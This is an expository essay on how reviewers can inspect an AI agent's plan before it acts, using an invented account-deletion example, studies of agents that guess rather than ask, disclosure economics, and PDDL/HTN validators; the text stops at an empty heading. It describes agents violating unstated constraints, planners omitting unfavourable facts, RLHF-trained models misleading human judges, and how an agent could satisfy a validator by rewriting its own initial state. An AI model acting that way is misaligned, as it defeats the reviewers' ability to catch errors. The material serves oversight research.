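# Legible plans: how an AI system's plan can be inspected before it is carried out

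## What a plan is and what a reviewer needs to learn from it

A plan is a description, written in advance, of what a system intends to do to reach a goal. When an AI model has access to files, databases or payment accounts, a written plan lets someone object before it acts. For example, a person who reads that the system is about to delete a set of files can stop it, while someone who learns of the deletion from the log can recover the files only if there is a backup.

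A planner writes the plan, an executor carries it out, and a reviewer, who may be a person or another piece of software, judges it beforehand. Planner and executor may be one and the same model. A plan is legible if the reviewer can learn from it what the executor will do, on what assumptions and with what effects. (Roboticists use "legible" for something else: movement from which an onlooker can quickly infer the goal. A robot arm can move legibly without any written plan.)

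### How a language-model agent acts

Most of these systems are language-model agents. A language model produces only text, so an agent uses a program to carry out the actions that the text requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so the agent may have made many changes by the time that message arrives.

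This loop doesn't require a plan. The model picks each action after seeing the result of the last one, and it can finish the whole run without writing down what it intended to do. Codex has a built-in tool that lets the model record and update a task plan. But the plan is only part of the text from which the model generates its next action, so it can influence that action without determining it, and agents do sometimes depart from their plans. In long sessions, Codex also replaces the accumulated conversation with a shorter substitute, which may not preserve the exact wording of an early plan.

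### An invented example: deleting unused accounts

In an invented example, an administrator asks an agent to delete the accounts "unused for two years" from a company's database of 50,000 customer accounts. The agent finds a column holding the date of each customer's last login and selects the 4,120 accounts where that date is more than two years old. Of these, 310 belong to customers who use the service every day through a programming interface, which connects their own software to the company's. Connecting this way never updates the login date.

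An agent might write this plan before acting: "Find all accounts unused for two years, delete them, and report the total." The plan is easy to read, but a reviewer who approves it would cut off 310 active customers. The agent isn't deceiving anyone, because those accounts do look unused in the one column it checked, but the plan leaves out how it decided which accounts were unused.

### Drexler's open agencies and today's plan modes

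In AI safety, the case for plans as separate objects that people can inspect comes largely from Eric Drexler, who proposed an "open agency model" in 2023 while at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. An open agency divides goal-setting, planning and action among different systems and people. Generative models receive a goal as a prompt and propose many plans, most of which are discarded. Other systems criticise and compare the proposals. Task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, under budgets and schedules, while independent monitors check results and guide revisions. Drexler was arguing against the picture of one powerful agent that holds its own goals, plans internally and then acts, following a strategy that people may never have seen.

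Legibility is almost a by-product of this arrangement. If one system writes the plan and another must act on it, the plan has to exist outside both of them, in a form the executor can interpret. Drexler adds that people may be able to interpret it too, "with caveats", and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. The caveats matter because a format that works between two models may not be one a person can follow. Drexler also stresses that his model describes roles, any of which a very capable system could fill. When a single model both plans and executes, there is less need to write things down, because the executor can draw on whatever the planner had in its prompt.

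The component systems might also collude. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* answers that planners compete with one another, critics and monitors have adversarial roles, and people make the choice with AI advice. This is a reasonable answer to collusion, but it helps less against a shared mistake. A critic that checks the deletion plan against the same login column will agree that the accounts look unused.

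Current coding agents offer a more limited version of the idea called plan mode, in which the agent can investigate and propose changes but must wait for approval before making them. Anthropic says that in its coding agent, Claude Code, the model reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan. Meanwhile, the program blocks edits to the source code, except in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. The user can approve the plan, send it back with comments, or rewrite it in a text editor. Approval switches the session to a different permission mode. The user then either confirms each edit or lets the agent proceed in "auto mode", where a second model screens its actions.

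Approving the plan switches on a general way of working without limiting the agent to the listed steps. In auto mode, the screening model blocks, among other things, actions that go beyond the user's request. As Anthropic describes it, the model checks actions against the request, not the plan.

### Forecast, instruction and authorisation

A plan can be a forecast of what the executor will do, an instruction to the executor, or a record of what somebody authorised. People often don't notice which of these they have in mind.

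The difference between a forecast, an instruction and an authorisation shows when behaviour differs from the plan. *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, retells an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper goes round with a shopping list, and a detective follows, writing down what goes into the basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper corrects the basket. A forecast is like the detective's list, except that it is written in advance. If behaviour differs from it, the forecast was wrong. An instruction is like the shopper's list, so if behaviour differs from it, the executor made the mistake. The test for an authorisation is whether the executor did something that nobody had permitted, and correcting the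 list or the basket afterwards does not settle that.

One plan can succeed in one of these uses and fail in another. Suppose the agent tells the administrator that it will delete 4,120 accounts, then notices the interface traffic halfway through and spares the 310, so that it deletes only 3,810. The forecast was wrong and the executor departed from the letter of its instruction, but it stayed well within what the administrator had allowed. Or suppose it deletes all 4,120 and then erases the backups to free some disk space. The forecast deletions all happened and the executor followed every instruction, but nobody authorised it to erase the backups. A plan that reads "delete no more than 5,000 accounts and finish by midnight" works as a limit on the executor but not as an instruction, because the executor can't tell from it which accounts to delete.

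Agre and Chapman (1989) argued in *What Are Plans For?* that what plans are like depends on how people use them. They contrasted a plan as a program, which the executor runs as a fixed procedure, with a plan as communication, which the executor follows much as a person follows directions in ordinary language. The deletion plan is communication, because whatever reads it has to work out what "unused" means from the columns it finds. Claude Code has an optional setting that makes plans harder to use this way by clearing the context from the planning stage on approval. The written plan then has to contain whatever the executor needs from the earlier research.

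Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, distinguished a loose sense of "model" from a strict one. In the loose sense, a plan stands for an action so that people can think ahead about it. In the strict sense, a model has the same structure as the thing it represents, as a model of DNA has parts that match the parts of the molecule. Most plans that agents write are models only in the loose sense. An agent may make two hundred tool calls to carry out a three-line plan, and a reviewer cannot predict those calls from the plan.

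Companies have thought hardest about authorisation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires a "scope of autonomy" that user and assistant both understand. The scope covers the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects the user accepts (money, time, access to data), and the points at which the assistant must pause and ask. The assistant must stay within it even when an action outside it seems to be in the user's interest. The *Model Spec* is not evidence that models behave this way.

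In the deletion case, the record of authorisation is ambiguous because the one-sentence plan doesn't specify whether the administrator approved a description ("unused for two years") or a particular set of 4,120 rows. If the administrator approved the description, 310 of the deletions were never authorised, whereas approving the rows would have authorised them all. The company would probably discover this ambiguity only after customers had begun to complain.

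### What the reviewer has to find out

To judge the deletion before it happens, a reviewer needs roughly the following.

- The steps: which operations the executor will perform, in what order and on which objects. Here that means the rule that selects the accounts, and whether "delete" means erasing the record or merely deactivating it.
- The assumptions, meaning whatever the plan relies on that nobody has established at the time of review. The agent assumes that an old login date means an unused account, and this is where the error lies.
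- The expected effects, the changes in the world that the planner predicts. After the deletion, 45,880 accounts should remain and no customer should lose a service they use.
- The resources: time, money, data and access. The agent needs permission to write to the live database, which is a good deal more than it needed to write the plan.
- The stopping conditions, under which the executor must halt or ask. "Stop if any selected account shows traffic in the last 30 days" would have saved the 310 customers even though nobody had spotted the faulty assumption.

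OpenAI wants scopes recorded in a semi-structured form so that its platform can validate, enforce and audit them. It suggests fields for permitted tools, constraints on those tools, a cutoff time, a maximum cost and free-text details. It also requires every scope to include a timer after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope. For irreversible actions, OpenAI recommends backups, dry runs and a record of what the assistant did.

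The suggested record has no field for assumptions. The planner would have to put them in the free text, and might leave them out. In OpenAI's worked example, a business trip to London with a budget of $4,000, the assistant notes that it will assume the traveller prefers non-stop flights, which the traveller can easily correct. But a deletion with the right tool, the right deadline and no cost would pass a check of every fixed field even if it still included the 310 accounts.

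A longer list of questions is not always better. OpenAI warns that if a scope is so narrow that users must confirm trivial actions, they could learn to confirm everything. Some gaps in a plan are also deliberate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while controlling side effects. A plan that left nothing to the executor would take the reviewer about as long to check as the work itself.

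### Readable, complete and true

A plan should be readable, complete for the question the reviewer is asking, and accurate about what the executor later does. These properties vary independently, so a readable plan may still be incomplete or inaccurate.

The agent's one-sentence plan is readable, and it is true in the sense that the agent then does what it wrote, as it understood the words. But it leaves out what matters most here, whether any current customer will lose access. A printout of 4,120 deletion commands, one per account number, could match the agent's later actions exactly, but hardly anyone could learn much from reading it, and it would still leave out whether the accounts are in use. A better plan would name the login column, give the number of accounts, and state that the executor will check for interface traffic before deleting anything. That plan would be readable and would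 answer the question about access, but it is true only if the executor really runs the check, which a reviewer cannot establish by reading. Somebody has to compare the plan with the executor's actions, or build the check into the software so that the deletion cannot start without it.

Whether a plan is complete depends on who is reviewing it. If a plan would delete accounts from a database, an engineer wants to know whether other parts of the database refer to those accounts, while a lawyer wants to know whether the company has a duty to keep the records. A plan that answers the engineer's question may not address the lawyer's. Even when the plan contains the answer, it helps only if the reviewer notices it, which depends partly on how the plan is laid out.

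### Structured transparency

If different reviewers need different facts, somebody has to decide who sees what. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for a system that enforces standards, fixed in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. A secret ballot is an old example, because everyone learns the total and nobody learns how a neighbour voted. A bomb-sniffing dog is another, since it can signal that a bag is safe without revealing anything else inside. Drexler suggested the name, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* applies the idea to rival powers that need to verify each other's intentions without giving up their secrets.

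Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts and illustrate them with a letter. The envelope keeps the carrier from reading it (input privacy). The writer leaves out sensitive matters the recipient should not learn (output privacy). A signature shows who wrote it (input verification), and a wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with it (output verification). A safe that only the recipient can open represents control over the whole arrangement (flow governance).

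Their examples concern personal data, but the scheme also applies quite well to plans. To check the deletion, a reviewer needs only the selection rule, the total, and the number of selected accounts with recent traffic of any kind, which is 310. The obvious method, exporting the 4,120 accounts, would also reveal names, email addresses and payment histories. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. A driver's licence, for example, shows a doorman everything on the card when he needs only an age. The company would also lose much of its control over where copies of the export go, and the reviewer would become one more person who could misuse them.

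For this to work, the reviewer must be able to trust the figures, which is the purpose of the verification parts. The count should come from the live database, not from the planner's own prose, and the reviewer needs some assurance that the query ran as written. Flow governance would determine who may change the plan after the reviewer approves it. Trask and colleagues point out that privacy and verification are in tension. In the deletion case, if the company kept its interface traffic confidential, it would be withholding from the reviewer the one piece of information that exposes the mistake.

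## Plans in ordinary language: ambiguity, omission and selective emphasis

Coding agents usually write their plans in prose. Almost anyone can read prose, but one sentence can fit several different courses of action. A reviewer can test a sentence by asking what an executor could do and still claim to have followed it. The deletion plan, "Find all accounts unused for two years, delete them, and report the total", permits too many different actions.

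### Five kinds of gap

A plan to delete unused accounts is ambiguous. "Unused" could mean that nobody has logged in to the account, or that nobody has used the service through it by any route. An executor would delete 4,120 accounts under the first meaning and 3,810 under the second. "Delete" could also mean either erasing a record or deactivating it, so the plan allows at least four outcomes.

A vague phrase has one meaning but no sharp boundary. If the agent had written "long-dormant accounts", the phrase wouldn't determine whether to include an account last used 20 months ago. Asking the writer which meaning they intended often resolves an ambiguity, but the writer of a vague phrase may have no cutoff in mind, and then somebody has to choose one.

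A plan is underspecified where it leaves a choice open. A plan to delete accounts, for example, might let the executor choose whether to delete them in batches or all at once, and whether to keep their invoices. Most open choices don't matter, but deleting in batches would matter if a customer complained after the first hundred deletions and somebody wanted to stop the rest.

An omission is a relevant fact that the writer knows and leaves out. In the original example, the agent didn't know about the 310 customers because it never looked at the interface traffic, so leaving them out was not an omission. It would have been one if the agent had queried the traffic records, found the 310 customers and written the same sentence. Even then, it could have been a mistake. The agent might have treated the traffic as irrelevant, or the surrounding program might have shortened the conversation and lost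 the result before the model wrote the plan.

Selective emphasis is the presentation of true statements in a way that leads the reader to a false conclusion. For example, "More than 92% of the selected accounts show no activity of any kind" and "310 customers will lose a service they use every day" can both be accurate descriptions of the same deletion. A reviewer who saw only the percentage would probably approve it.

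A planner can produce any of these gaps without intending to mislead, and the wording alone rarely shows whether it intended to. The 310 customers lose access either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. A planner that made an error needs better information, whereas one that tends to leave out bad news will keep doing so however much it knows.

### How readers fill the gaps

Readers often miss gaps because they fill them without noticing. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with them and work out what the speaker must therefore mean. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way, beyond the literal content, "implicature". In his account, a cooperative speaker follows four groups of maxims: quantity (giving as much information as the purpose requires, and no more), quality (not saying what they believe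 is false or lack evidence for), relation (being relevant) and manner (being clear, brief and orderly).

A reviewer who applies these maxims to the deletion plan infers a lot that it doesn't state. A cooperative writer would have mentioned it if hundreds of the accounts were in daily use, so presumably they aren't (quantity). The agent must also have had evidence that the accounts were unused (quality). Yet the agent could add "I checked logins only" without contradicting the plan. Grice used this possibility of cancelling an inference to distinguish implicature from literal content.

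Grice noted that someone who quietly breaks a maxim of conversation is liable to mislead. An agent can mislead readers in the same way by leaving out a fact it never had, because they draw the same inferences as if it had withheld the fact.

The gap may also begin with the person who makes the request. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often leave out what seems obvious to them. The administrator didn't ask the agent to spare customers who still use the service because that seemed obvious. This makes the administrator a poor reviewer of the resulting plan, since someone who thought the exception too obvious to mention will probably read it into the agent's sentence as well.

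### When silence should count as bad news

A more suspicious reader could assume that whatever a plan leaves out is probably unfavourable. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that, under certain conditions, this suspicion forces whoever holds the information to disclose nearly all of it. Economists call this argument unravelling.

Suppose every plan has a safety grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each grade equally likely. The planner has access to the grade and can either prove it without effort or stay silent, but it cannot lie about it. It aims to make the reviewer's estimate of the grade as high as possible. The reviewer knows all of this except the grade.

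1. If every planner stayed silent, the reviewer would estimate the average grade, 3. Planners with a 4 or a 5 can do better by revealing their grades, so they do.
2. Silence now comes only from planners with a 1, 2 or 3, whose average is 2. A planner with a 3 therefore reveals it.
3. The remaining silent planners average 1.5, so a planner with a 2 reveals that too.
4. Only planners with a 1 have no reason to speak, and the reviewer can safely take silence to mean the worst grade.

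Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows that the argument fails when some writers have nothing to disclose and the reader can't tell them from writers who are holding something back. Suppose that 50 out of 100 planners never learned their grade and can't prove that they didn't. Their average grade is 3. The other 50 know their grades, with 10 planners at each grade from 1 to 5. If the 20 who know they have a 1 or a 2 keep quiet, the silent group numbers 70 and its average grade is (50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70, or about 2.57. A planner who knows they have a 2 gains by staying silent, but one who knows they have a 3 gains by disclosing it, so the unravelling stops there.

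A reviewer of agent plans is usually in the position Dye describes. The deletion plan doesn't mention interface traffic, which could mean that the agent never checked it or that it checked and left the result out. A log of the agent's database queries would help the reviewer tell which happened, as would a plan format that requires the agent to list what it did not check. The reviewer in these models already knows which fact is missing, but an administrator who has never heard of the programming interface cannot conclude anything from a plan that omits it.

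People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a laboratory game. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to the receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. If unravelling were complete, receivers would guess 1 whenever the sender stayed silent. Instead, senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones, and they withheld more when they expected receivers to respond to silence with higher guesses. Those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers guessed too high when the sender stayed silent.

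Receivers in the feedback condition can learn quickly because they see the true number after each round. A reviewer who approves the deletion, however, may not hear about the 310 customers until days later, if at all, and may never connect their complaints with a sentence missing from the plan.

### What agents' plans contain

*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) examines plans that software developers had saved alongside their code. The researchers searched 36,710 public code repositories for plan files in the folders that three coding tools use. They found 85 files in 10 repositories, averaging 876 words. One repository contained 66 of the files, 64 of them added by one contributor, so the sample partly reflects one person's habits. It also leaves out every plan that a developer approved and then discarded.

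The researchers sorted the main sections of each plan by content. The most common were implementation steps (54 of the 85 files), the files and locations to change (46), and testing and validation (40). Descriptions of the project's current state appeared in 29, and design constraints and decisions in 21. One of the more careful plans, for moving a project's automated tests to a new service, required the developers to prove that the replacement worked before retiring the old one.

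None of the nine categories covers assumptions, risks or cost. Writers may have mentioned these in other sections, but the study found no recurring section for them. It also found no plans for clarifying requirements or exploring alternative designs.

Abubakar and colleagues suggest that a plan should contain at least steps, locations and validation, and that a plan missing one of these is probably underspecified. This is a sensible minimum for instructing an executor, but like OpenAI's suggested fields, it wouldn't protect the 310 customers. A deletion plan could include all three and end with a check that 45,880 accounts remain.

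### Whether agents ask or guess

A planner that notices a gap in a request can ask about it, state an assumption and continue, or choose an interpretation without mentioning it. Recent experiments suggest that agents do the last of these much of the time.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave them to three agents that search the web and write reports. Even with every kind of detail removed that the researchers could remove, the agents showed no sign of noticing in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and the set of questions. They asked for clarification in at most 18% of runs. In one case, the researchers replaced a species name with "a fungus", and the agent's answer shifted to other fungi and met 25% of the marking criteria instead of 75%. Across the experiment, citations were about as accurate as they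 were before details were removed, so a user could check every citation and still not discover that the report answered the wrong question.

Agents that stated an assumption did not give better answers than agents that gave no sign of noticing the gap, and in three of the four conditions their answers lost more quality. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, which are harder to fill by guessing. A reviewer can still correct a stated assumption, but only if they see it before the agent proceeds.

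It matters which part of a request is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks, both with full instructions and with versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models ran in four harnesses (the programs that carry out a model's actions), for 20,160 runs in total. The researchers scored separately whether an agent finished the work and whether it kept to the original constraints.

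| Instructions | Finished the work | Kept the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was unclear, agents often failed in ways the user would notice. When the constraints were missing, they finished as often as before but broke the rules almost every time. The zero is a little unfair to the agents, since nobody had told them those rules and agents that asked a question got no reply. But an agent that doesn't know of a rule has little reason to ask about it. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have recovered a fair amount of unfinished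 work but prevented few of the violations. In the deletion request, the administrator likewise never stated the rule about active customers.

The tasks in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are even closer to the example. Many of the 69 tasks involve deleting old code branches, test data or packages. The researchers varied how clearly the instruction identified the object, and the agents ran without human approval. When the instruction named a unique object, 68% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and went no further than necessary. When the instruction used a loose phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", that share fell to 9%, and 75% of the actions affected a wrong object. Telling agents that the operation affected a shared or production system barely changed how often they acted (64.0%, compared with 65.5% otherwise).

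Agents asked for clarification more often as the object became less certain, but not steadily more often as the intended action became vaguer. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can ask which of several objects the user means, but has nothing definite to ask about when the purpose is vague. The harness also affected how often agents asked, with one model asking in 32% of runs in its developer's own harness and 11% in another. The models in this study are now fairly old.

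Newer models still rarely ask the user questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of the information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model did so in more than 5%. The questions were often poor. Of the 609 asked across all models, 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, and 24% concerned something the user had left out.

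Agents can do much better when they ask questions. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 programming tasks from real freelance jobs, gave agents an incomplete request and told them to clarify it with a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-5.6 Luna produced software that passed every test in 6% of tasks without contact with the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when given the full requirements from the start. The figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%.

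A model may notice an ambiguity in a request and still not mention the assumption it made to resolve it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) summarises earlier work finding that models often recognise an ambiguity when asked about it, yet otherwise answer the same request directly. This looks more like habit than concealment, and it varies by developer. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. Most GPT and Claude models, apart from some smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often left them unstated. When an assumption is left out, a traveller without a car might book a hotel before finding out that the itinerary requires driving. The models' descriptions of their typical behaviour matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the study's 23 traits, so asking a model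 whether it states its assumptions is not a good substitute for checking.

A reviewer can look for hidden readings without relying on the planner to report them. ClarifyGPT, an earlier method that *CONTRA* (2026) uses for comparison, generates several programs from the same request and asks a question where they behave differently. This roughly automates asking which executions a sentence permits. According to *CONTRA*, the method produces many unnecessary questions. It would also miss a mistake that all the programs share, such as relying on the login date.

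### Training for approval

Developers train many language models partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. This may reward plans for being persuasive, which is a concern for plan review.

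Suppose that reviewers accept or reject deletion plans and that training rewards acceptance. Reviewers reject a plan that reports 310 active customers, which the planner found by checking the interface traffic, but accept a shorter, cleaner plan from a planner that never checked. Over many plans, this training strengthens the habit of not checking, even though no planner has hidden anything. It would equally strengthen the habit of checking and leaving out the result. Because both habits earn the same reward, training alone does not distinguish planners that don't know about the customers from planners that conceal them.

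The argument depends on how reviewers behave. If they rejected any deletion plan that failed to mention interface traffic, the same training would reward planners for checking it. Reviewers with time and access to the database would also catch many errors that a hurried reader misses. But if reviewers resemble the receivers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, they will not be suspicious enough of what a plan leaves out, and training on their approval will make such omissions more common.

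*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) provided early experimental support. People with limited time judged a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. After ordinary RLHF, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs, although the researchers had not trained the model to deceive. The study did not test plans, but a reviewer who must judge a plan in a few minutes is in much the same position.

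Something similar happened in a public product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. One possible remedy is to have models argue against each other in front of the judge, which gives an opponent a reason to point out what a persuasive answer leaves out. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that this helps when an AI model gives the feedback. (Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.) Human reviewers may not respond to a debate in the same way.

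Developers could instead reward planners for results, but then they have to decide what counts as a good result. Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding agents for completing tasks encourages them to act when they should ask. The deletion, for example, would earn the full reward if developers measured only completion and not how many customers lost access.

A developer could test whether a planner's omissions are ordinary errors by giving it equally important facts, some favouring approval and some against it, and checking which ones appear in the plan. A careless planner should omit both kinds about equally often. If it omits the unfavourable facts more often, it has a bias that reviewers need to know about, although training for approval could have produced that bias without any intent to deceive.

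## Formal planning languages and what a validator can prove

A formal planning language is much less ambiguous than prose because its users must define every fact and action that a plan may mention. A program called a validator can then check the plan. Most of these languages descend from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at SRI International in 1971. The standard one today is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues created in 1998 so that planners could compete on the same problems.

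### States, actions and valid plans

In STRIPS, a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact outside the set counts as false. An action has three lists: its preconditions (facts that must be true before it can happen), its additions (facts it makes true) and its deletions (facts it makes false). A planning problem also needs an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts that must be true at the end.

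Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, give the usual rule for moving from one state to the next. If the preconditions of action *a* are all true in state *s*, the next state is:

γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Applying an action to a state removes the facts that the action deletes, then adds the facts that it adds, and leaves the rest unchanged. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions are true when its turn comes and the last state contains the whole goal.

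PDDL divides this information between two files. The domain file defines the kinds of fact and the actions, and the same domain file can serve many problems. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

### Checking the deletion plan

The account deletion needs only two actions. In the code below, `?a` stands for any account, and `not` marks a fact that the action deletes.

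```
(:action back-up
  :parameters (?a)
  :precondition (stored ?a)
  :effect (backed-up ?a))

(:action delete
  :parameters (?a)
  :precondition (and (stored ?a) (inactive ?a) (backed-up ?a))
  :effect (and (deleted ?a) (not (stored ?a))))
```

For a single account, a1, the goal is `deleted a1` and the plan is `back-up a1` followed by `delete a1`. A validator checks it like this:

1. The initial state is {stored a1, inactive a1}.
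2. `back-up a1` requires `stored a1`, which is true. The new state is {stored a1, inactive a1, backed-up a1}.
3. `delete a1` requires all three of those facts, and all three are true. The new state is {inactive a1, backed-up a1, deleted a1}.
4. The goal is in the final state, so the plan is valid.

If the two actions were reversed, the plan would fail immediately, because a1 would have no backup at the deletion step. The full plan has 8,240 actions, two for each of the 4,120 accounts, and a computer can check them all in moments.

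Suppose the agent wrote the problem file by marking as `inactive` every account whose last login was more than two years ago. The initial state is then wrong for 310 accounts that are still active. The validator accepts the plan anyway, because it reads only the files and never queries the database. Its proof is correct, but it shows only that the plan will reach the goal if the initial state is accurate and the actions do exactly what their definitions specify.

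A stricter goal would not necessarily help. The administrator could add the fact `has-service` for every customer and require it to still be true at the end. But the definition of `delete` doesn't mention `has-service`, and STRIPS leaves unmentioned facts unchanged. The validator would therefore confirm that all 310 customers still have a service at the end of a plan that deletes their accounts.

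A new precondition might not help either. Suppose the domain file forbids deleting any account with the fact `recent-traffic`. If the agent never looked at the interface traffic, the problem file contains no such facts, so the validator treats them as false and accepts the plan again. It would be safer to require a positive fact, such as `traffic-checked-and-absent`, which a separate program adds only after querying the traffic records. Then the validator would reject the plan if the check was missing.

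No domain model can include everything that might matter, but writing one makes some assumptions easier to find. The deletion now depends on the word `inactive`, and a reviewer can ask where its values come from. The agent's reliance on login dates didn't appear in the prose plan.

### What VAL reports

The best-known validator is VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox described in 2004. It reads a domain file, a problem file and a plan, and reports whether the plan is valid. It also handles later versions of PDDL that include durations and numerical quantities. In its detailed mode, VAL lists the facts each action adds and deletes. If a plan fails, VAL identifies the action whose precondition was false and suggests a repair.

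The suggested repair can be to make the missing fact true, such as setting `inactive` to true for an account that lacks it. This helps someone debugging a file, but an agent that writes its own problem file could follow the advice literally, and the plan would then pass. This is a good reason to have something other than the planner produce the initial state.

### Hierarchical task networks

A STRIPS plan may contain any actions, provided that it reaches the goal. If the deletion domain included an action for erasing backups, the agent could append that action and the validator would still accept the plan, because the goal covers only deleted accounts.

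Hierarchical task networks (HTNs) also restrict how a planner may reach a result. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) describes a planner that starts from tasks to carry out, not just a state to reach. An executor can perform a primitive task directly, but a compound task must first be broken down. A method gives one way to break it into smaller tasks, with constraints on their order. Travelling to New York, for example, might have separate methods for flying, driving and taking the train. The planner keeps replacing compound tasks until only primitive ones remain, then looks for an order that satisfies all the constraints.

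Only plans that a planner can derive in this way count as solutions. Erol and colleagues give the example of a traveller who has no driving licence. A STRIPS planner might propose learning to drive and then driving to New York. Someone who finds this unacceptable can restrict the driving method to people who already have a licence. Tasks can also express things that goals can't. Buying a house achieves the goal of having one, but it doesn't carry out the task of building one.

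For the deletion, a company might write two methods for retiring an account, one for accounts whose owners don't respond to a notice and one for owners who have asked to leave. Part of the resulting plan could look like this:

```
retire-unused-accounts
  retire-account a1     (method: no response to notice)
    check-traffic a1
    notify-owner a1
    back-up a1
    delete a1
  retire-account a2     (method: owner's request)
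    back-up a2
    delete a2
```

An auditor with only the flat list of six actions would see that the agent deleted a2 without checking its traffic, but couldn't tell whether this was a mistake. The tree gives the reason, so the auditor can look for the owner's request. A reader can also start at the top level and open only the branches that seem doubtful. An action that erased the backups would have no place in the tree, since no method includes it.

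That protection depends on the rules of the formalism. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) also covers a variant in which the planner may insert primitive tasks that no method calls for. This can help when the methods are incomplete, but it would again allow the agent to erase the backups.

### How hard it is to check a plan

Checking a STRIPS plan takes one pass through its actions, though finding the plan may be far harder. Checking whether a list of actions follows from a task network is more difficult, because the auditor must work out which methods could have produced it. If the methods leave the order of some tasks open, actions from different branches can mix, and the number of possible explanations grows very quickly.

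Behnke and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a complete explanation quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The result holds even if the auditor already has the actions in an order that works, and even for some very simple networks whose actions have no preconditions or effects. The problem becomes much easier if every method puts its tasks in a complete order. The actions for each task then form an unbroken block, and checking the plan is like parsing a sentence with a grammar.

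Deciding whether a task network has any valid plan is harder still. Erol and colleagues proved that the problem is undecidable in general, which means no program can give the right answer for every network. The table lists the main results and their conditions.

| Question | Condition | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is this STRIPS plan valid? | The plan is a sequence of actions | Polynomial time |
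| Does this plan follow from the task network? | Methods may leave the order open | NP-complete |
| Does this plan follow from the task network? | Every method fixes a complete order | Polynomial time |
| Does the task network have any valid plan? | No restrictions | Undecidable |
| Does the task network have any valid plan? | Complete order, no variables | Decidable in exponential time |
| Does the task network have any valid plan? | Complete order, no variables, only primitive tasks | Polynomial time |

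(Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, which usually makes it practical.)

Undecidability is a problem for planners, but much less so for a reviewer who already has a plan to check. The NP-completeness result matters more to reviewers and is a reason to ask for the tree as well as the actions. If the planner records every method it applied, which action came from which task, and the final order, the reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct any of this. The result describes the worst case, however, and the deletion methods above have a fixed order, so even the flat list of actions would be easy to check.

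### Translating requests into PDDL

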